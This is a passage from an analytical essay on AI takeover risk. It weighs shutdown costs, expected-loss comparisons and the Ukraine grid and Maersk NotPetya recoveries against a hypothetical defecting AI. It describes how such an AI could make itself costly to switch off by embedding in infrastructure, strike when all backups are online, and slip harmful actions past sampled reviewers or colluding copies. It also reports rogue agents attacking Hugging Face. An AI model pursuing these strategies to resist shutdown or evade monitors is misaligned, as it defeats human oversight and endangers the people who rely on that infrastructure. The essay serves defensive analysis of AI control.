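The first two gains would also reduce the number of people an AI needed. If each worker produced six times as much, 5 million people could do work that now takes 30 million. The actual reduction may be smaller, since better advice doesn't remove the need for somebody at each mine and power line. Still, the estimate suggests that an AI's dependence on people could weaken considerably before robots can replace them.

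The additional output could then go into building robots. Forethought tentatively estimates that, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control the robots, their number could double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. People might go along with this for the same reasons they build factories now, without any AI having to force them.

The writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines might treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines this idea with a model of two populations. When AI depends completely on people for its upkeep, human survival limits how far the AI population can grow. But a sufficiently autonomous AI population can keep growing while the human population declines. Dependence can also weaken without any new robots, because each AI receives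 less human upkeep as the number of AIs rises.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) uses economic models to argue, similarly, that a hostile and vastly stronger AI would not necessarily be catastrophic for people. It considers an AI that people can punish, one that must compete with rivals for what people produce, and one that has no rivals. The bleakest case is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future. An AI would have a much larger stake if it expected to rely on human labour for decades than if it expected robots to replace people within a few years.

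An AI with a stake in people's survival could still treat them badly. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that the weaker side of such a relationship survives on the stronger side's terms, much as domesticated animals do. It also argues that people lose their bargaining power as AI stops needing them. Controlling the supply of chips, for instance, would give people little power over an AI that could make its own. Laws and other institutions might protect people for longer, but only while the AI would lose a lot by breaking with those institutions compared with what it could gain.

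### The cost of switching AI off

As long as AI depends on people, they can in principle cut off its electricity. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that this works well for a model on known computers. Cutting the power becomes harder when people can't identify the danger in time, when the danger extends to machines they can't reach, or when switching the AI off would create a greater hazard.

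Before people could use their control of infrastructure to stop an AI, they would have to know that it had defected. OpenAI fully controlled the computers running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it had no reason to stop them while it didn't know about the attack. In the *Infinite Potential* exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation, participants acted as senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their most important needs was to establish who was responsible, because the international response depended on it. The AI in the scenario also controlled some water and power systems, so people couldn't assume that they still controlled the infrastructure.

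People trying to shut down a rogue AI would also have to find every copy. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in many data centres and that a rogue AI might spread to others, so stopping it could mean shutting down large parts of the internet. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Vox that people discussing these scenarios tend to present "wild options" as viable. If Cotra is right that a hidden rogue deployment will soon be possible, the developer's records would not include the copies that most need to be shut down.

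Then people would have to agree to act. If a shutdown needed five governments, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of joining, all five would join only about a third of the time. A clear emergency would probably make them all more likely to join, but in an ambiguous one each might wait for the others. People would face some of the same coordination problems as AIs plotting together, though people could discuss them openly.

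Even a united response could be very disruptive. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch an AI off but find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. If AI ran payments, deliveries and hospital records, stopping it could cause an outage much worse than CrowdStrike's. The sudden loss of a data centre can also affect other people. 404 Media describes a data centre that disconnected from a grid serving 67 million customers and made lights flicker in homes from Washington to Chicago.

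A defecting AI could deliberately make people depend on it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a warning by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that clever agents might embed themselves in power grids, financial systems or people's personal lives to become harder to deactivate. But a patient AI might not have to do anything, since companies have their own reasons to hand infrastructure work to AI.

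The effect on a decision to shut down can be estimated. Let C be the cost of a shutdown, H the harm from a defection that people don't stop, and r the chance that a shutdown would stop it. If people weigh the costs evenly, they should act once they think the probability of defection is above

C ÷ (r × H).

Suppose H is 1,000 and a shutdown is certain to work. If C is 1, people should switch the AI off once they think there is a 0.1 percent chance that it is defecting. If they rely on it so heavily that C is 100, they should wait until that chance reaches 10 percent, and if C is 500, they should wait until it reaches 50 percent. A less reliable shutdown raises the threshold. If the shutdown had only an even chance of working, the threshold for a C of 100 would be 20 percent. A defector could therefore become safer from shutdown, without hiding any better, if people came to rely on it more.

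In practice people might wait even longer. The harm from a shutdown is immediate and easy to see, and whoever orders one may be blamed if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. The shutdowns of 2026 are weak evidence on this. OpenAI could stop the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack without disrupting any bank or hospital.

People can keep C low by preserving ways to work without AI. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backup systems, staff who retain the necessary skills, and rehearsed procedures for switching over. Ukraine's grid operators recovered quickly from the 2016 cyberattack because they still had staff who knew how to run the grid by hand.

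## Whether the constraints make up for the lost recovery conditions

Staff who can run a power grid by hand are useful even after every attempt to prevent an attack has failed. But some of the four constraints on a defector only make defection less likely, while others also limit the damage once it has begun.

### Before and after defection begins

Early exposure and the need for secret coordination mainly make defection less likely to start. If people catch an AI in a test, or an informer reports a plot, there may be nothing to recover from. Partial preparation and dependence on human-run infrastructure can help both to prevent defection and to recover from it.

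| Constraint | Before defection begins | Once it is under way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early exposure | People stop or retrain the AI | Records of earlier misbehaviour may help people find the cause |
| Secret coordination | Informers or messages give the plan away | Agents may get in each other's way |
| Partial preparation | An AI that isn't ready may not try | Backups and tools that the AI never reached still work |
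| Dependence on human-run infrastructure | An AI that needs people has a reason not to attack them | The AI has to leave some power and networks running, and people may be able to switch it off |

Only two of the constraints, partial preparation and infrastructure dependence, can directly substitute for a lost recovery condition. For example, if a defector corrupts a company's main backups but has no time to find a second set, its incomplete preparation leaves people something to restore from. A high risk of informers might make such an attack less likely, but it doesn't help a company recover once its backups are gone.

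### Comparing expected losses

A lower chance of defection can still make up for worse damage on average. The usual way to compare the two is expected loss, which is how often something happens multiplied by the average damage it does. Let f be the number of serious software faults a year and F the average damage from each, and let d and D be the same quantities for defection. The constraints compensate if d × D is no greater than f × F, or

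f ÷ d ≥ D ÷ F.

The constraints make up for the lost recovery conditions only if defection is rarer than faults by at least the same factor as its damage is greater. If a defection does ten times as much damage as a fault, for example, it must happen at most a tenth as often. This comparison includes damage that people eventually repair, whereas the earlier comparison of p × q counted only failures that they cannot reverse.

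Suppose, with invented figures, that a serious fault happens once every five years and a defection would do a thousand times as much damage. Defection passes the test if it happens no more than once in 5,000 years, a yearly chance of 0.02 percent. If 6 percent of attempts succeeded, as in the example with four independent hurdles, and failed attempts did no damage, AIs could make no more than one attempt every 300 years for defection to pass. Even at that rate, the total expected loss would be double the loss from faults alone.

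Defection does not have to be as rare if people keep some means of recovery. Suppose that in nine defections out of ten, surviving backups limit the damage to ten times that of a fault, and that without them the damage is 1,000 times that of a fault. The average damage is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 109 times that of a fault, and defection could happen about once every 545 years. If the backups survived in 99 cases out of 100, the average would be about 20 times, and the limit would be about once a century. About half of that average would still come from the one case in 100 in which no backups survive.

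### Where the comparison breaks down

Expected loss is a good measure for damage that people can repair, because good and bad years even out. In the example, the expected loss from one defection in 5,000 years equals that from a thousand faults over the same period. People recover between faults and can learn from each one, but later good years cannot make up for a permanent loss, so the chance that one ever happens matters more than the average yearly loss. A yearly chance of 0.02 percent adds up to about 2 percent over a century and 18 percent over a thousand years.

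A permanent loss is also hard to measure. If it does the same damage every year forever, the total has no limit, and even a tiny chance of defection fails the test. Economists avoid this by discounting, or giving later years less weight. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a permanent loss counts as about 33 years' worth of damage. At 0.1 percent, it counts as 1,000 years' worth, so the constraints would have to be thirty times stronger than at 3 percent. Learning more about AI would not settle which rate is right.

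The other difficulty is that nobody knows d, the yearly chance of defection. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that d is 1 in 100,000, well within the limit of 1 in 5,000, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 100. The weighted average is about 1 in 1,000, five times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the person considers unlikely. Experience can't resolve the doubt, since it would take about 15,000 years without a defection to show with 95 percent confidence that d was below 1 in 5,000.

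The damage is somewhat easier to study, because human attackers have already destroyed other people's means of recovery.

### Ukraine's power grid, 2015

On 23 December 2015, hackers switched off substations at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within about 30 minutes. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) estimates that 225,000 customers lost power. SANS trains security specialists, and E-ISAC shares warnings among North American electricity companies.

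The hackers also set out to delay the repair, and SANS and E-ISAC write that they "burned the bridges" behind them. They wiped computers and ruined the equipment that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, so operators could not have turned the power back on remotely even with working computers. They interfered with the backup power supply for at least one company's own buildings. Thousands of automated calls kept customers from getting through to a call centre.

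Staff went to the substations, took them out of automatic mode and closed the circuit breakers by hand. According to SANS, all service was back within three to six hours, while the control system was still infected.

Maschmeyer's figure of 230,000 people is probably too low, because 225,000 customers lost power and one customer can be a whole household. SANS and E-ISAC count at least 27 substations across the three companies and suspect that there were more. There almost certainly were, because they also cite a report of 30 at one company alone. The repair was also not complete after six hours. NDTV reported that the affected sites were still operating under constraints more than two months later.

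Recovery succeeded because the breakers still worked and the companies had people who knew how to operate them. An AI could not remove these conditions over a network, which makes them among the sceptics' best evidence. Each company also had its own crews, so an attack on many more companies would not necessarily have slowed each repair.

But the hackers had opened the breakers without destroying them. If a defector damaged equipment beyond repair, crews could not restore power just by closing breakers. SANS and E-ISAC warned that later attacks might be more severe, and advised companies to keep spare parts and be able to run sections of the grid separately. A defector could also attack again when staff returned to automatic control. The crews also relied on older ways of working, and SANS cautioned that companies that depend more on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their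 systems by hand.

### NotPetya at Maersk, 2017

The program NotPetya did the most damage of the five operations Maschmeyer studied. It reached the Danish shipping company Maersk on 27 June 2017, and the US and British governments later blamed Russia for the attack (Meyer 2018, *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*). Maersk handled about a fifth of world trade but was probably not a target. Its security chief, Andy Powell, called it a "collateral victim" (Infosecurity Magazine, *#GartnerSEC*).

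The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* gives Powell's account of the attack. NotPetya crippled Maersk's network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour. It destroyed almost every online copy of the company's directory, the system that controls who can use which computers and services. Without a directory, Maersk could rebuild individual machines but could not easily make them work together again.

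One copy survived because a power cut had taken a server in Lagos offline. Staff removed the server's hard drive, which the company flew out of Nigeria. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), Powell's predecessor Adam Banks estimates that this saved up to four weeks. Semperis, a company that sells protection for such directories, places the server in Accra, Ghana, but agrees that it survived because it was switched off.

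Maersk's recovery is famous for taking ten days. That figure comes from its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who said that staff reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in that time, according to SecurityWeek's *Maersk Reinstalled 50,000 Computers After NotPetya Attack*. CIO Dive reported that he thought this work would normally take at least six months. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation*, a contractor's account of its own work, reports that rebuilding everything took longer than ten days, and Banks says that getting the business fully back online took longer still.

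| Stage of recovery | Time | Account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directory restored | 9 days | The Daily Swig |
| PCs and servers reinstalled | 10 days | SecurityWeek |
| All technology rebuilt | 5 weeks | Deloitte |
| Business fully online | 3 months | Infosecurity Magazine |

These figures may all be right, since they measure different things. The costs are harder to reconcile. Snabe put the total at $250 million to $300 million. Computer Weekly (2019) reported that Banks told a London conference Maersk had lost $350 million in revenue. In 2025 Banks said that the attack and recovery had cost $700 million on top of any lost revenue. If both of his figures are correct, the total was over $1 billion, more than three times Snabe's estimate.

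Maersk had other advantages besides luck. NotPetya had not infected its mainframes, its Linux machines or the storage that held its backups, although the index to those backups was on an infected server. Employees processed about 80 percent of the usual volume by hand. They communicated over WhatsApp because the company's phones were down, and bought laptops from shops. Banks says Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 extra people, though Deloitte mentions only a team of more than 130 from its own staff. When shops ran out of USB sticks, the contractors and Microsoft sent the new software over their own networks to their local offices.

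Maersk's case may also make recovery look easier than it usually is. Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019) reports Powell's belief that several other companies suffered as much or more and never disclosed it. A consultant helping one American company at the time said it had lost its backups along with everything else and was rebuilding a network of more than 5,000 computers.

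### What an AI defector would leave in place

NotPetya spread without anyone choosing which of Maersk's machines to destroy. An AI directing the attack might have noticed that the Lagos server was offline and waited for the 48-hour power cut to end. Suppose a company has 100 copies of its directory, each independently offline 1 percent of the time. An attack at a random moment has a 63 percent chance of missing at least one copy. But an attacker that can see which copies are connected can wait until all 100 are online, which is the case 37 percent of the time.

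A copy that is always offline would protect the company much better. A defector could still corrupt the data before anyone copied it, so the company would need some copies from before the defector gained access. If the defector had kept access for years, as Volt Typhoon did in some networks, those copies might be too old to be of much use.

Victims would probably lose outside help as well. Maersk could borrow people, software and networks because most of the world's companies were unharmed. Even so, when Banks rang the head of Microsoft, other victims had already called. If a defector disabled thousands of large companies at once, they would compete for the same specialists. The defector could also tamper with the replacement software if it already had access to the contractors' networks.

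An AI that depended on human-run infrastructure would have to leave some of it working, and people could try to use it too. But the AI might be able to shut responders out of systems it was still using.

The two attacks also ended. The hackers in Ukraine did not keep fighting the crews at the substations, and a cleaned machine at Maersk stayed clean as long as NotPetya could not reach it. A defecting AI could watch the repair and respond to it, which neither case tests. The cases are good evidence that people can recover after losing some of their tools, but much weaker evidence that they can recover while an opponent keeps interfering.

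Maersk's three-month recovery was about nine times as long as the ten days or so that CrowdStrike's fleet took to return to its usual size. That is far below the thousandfold difference in the example, though one company's business and a count of working sensors are not really comparable. The scale of the attack and continued interference would have to account for much of the difference between nine and a thousand.

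### Constraints that need maintenance

A plausible position between the sceptics and the people who fear takeover is that the constraints are real but last only if people maintain them. Carlsmith's framework in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* is useful here. In it, an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best alternative. Developers can try to change what the AI wants, or they can use what he calls option control, which changes what the AI is able to do and what it would gain.

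Option control includes restricting an AI's tools and communication channels, checking its actions and securing the computers it runs on. It also means preparing the rest of the world, for instance by improving cybersecurity and helping countries respond together if an AI escapes. Measures inside the company mostly make a successful defection less likely, while a better response outside it would also limit the damage. Carlsmith also suggests rewarding cooperation, perhaps by giving an AI limited control of some computing power, so that fewer AIs would want to defect.

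Delegating more work to AI can weaken these restrictions even if nobody decides to relax them. Suppose a company's staff can check 1,000 randomly chosen AI actions a day and would always recognise a harmful one. If its AIs take 10,000 actions a day, a plan that needs five harmful actions has a 59 percent chance of going undetected. If the company gives its AIs ten times as much work without adding reviewers, the chance rises to 95 percent. A daily review could also come too late, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face took control of several clusters in less than 13 hours.

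Automation can erode the means of recovery in a similar way. If a tenth of the people who can run a grid by hand leave each year and the company trains no replacements, fewer than half will remain after seven years, and nobody would notice the loss on an ordinary day. If delegation tripled both the chance of a successful defection and the damage it would do, the expected damage would be nine times as large.

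Automation can also strengthen the constraints, because AI reviewers are cheaper and faster than human ones. Carlsmith thinks enough computing power could do much to make such checks quick and comprehensive. It also matters whether people can trust the reviewer. He counts very weak AIs as trusted because people can assume they aren't scheming. He doesn't count another copy of the AI under review as trusted, because the two might cooperate. Developers can test an untrusted reviewer by giving it examples of bad behaviour and seeing whether it reports them.

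People can also test the constraints. Carlsmith suggests that if an escape would take five steps, a team could attempt each one separately, so that no single success lets the AI out. Companies could test recovery by rebuilding an important system from offline copies, without help from AI, and timing the work. Powell thought Maersk should have been able to restore its directory in 24 hours, but it took nine days. A company that repeated the exercise every year would learn whether it was getting better or worse at recovering.

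Maintenance may not be enough as AIs become more capable. Carlsmith considers option control most promising for AIs that are not yet superintelligent, that is, not yet vastly better than people at all intellectual work. A superintelligent AI might use strategies that people could not foresee or recognise as they happened. Lowering its chance of success could still affect its decision about whether to defect, but he is very sceptical of any safety plan that depends on blocking all of its options. He thinks that by the time anyone builds such an AI, people will probably also need a mature science of shaping what AIs want.
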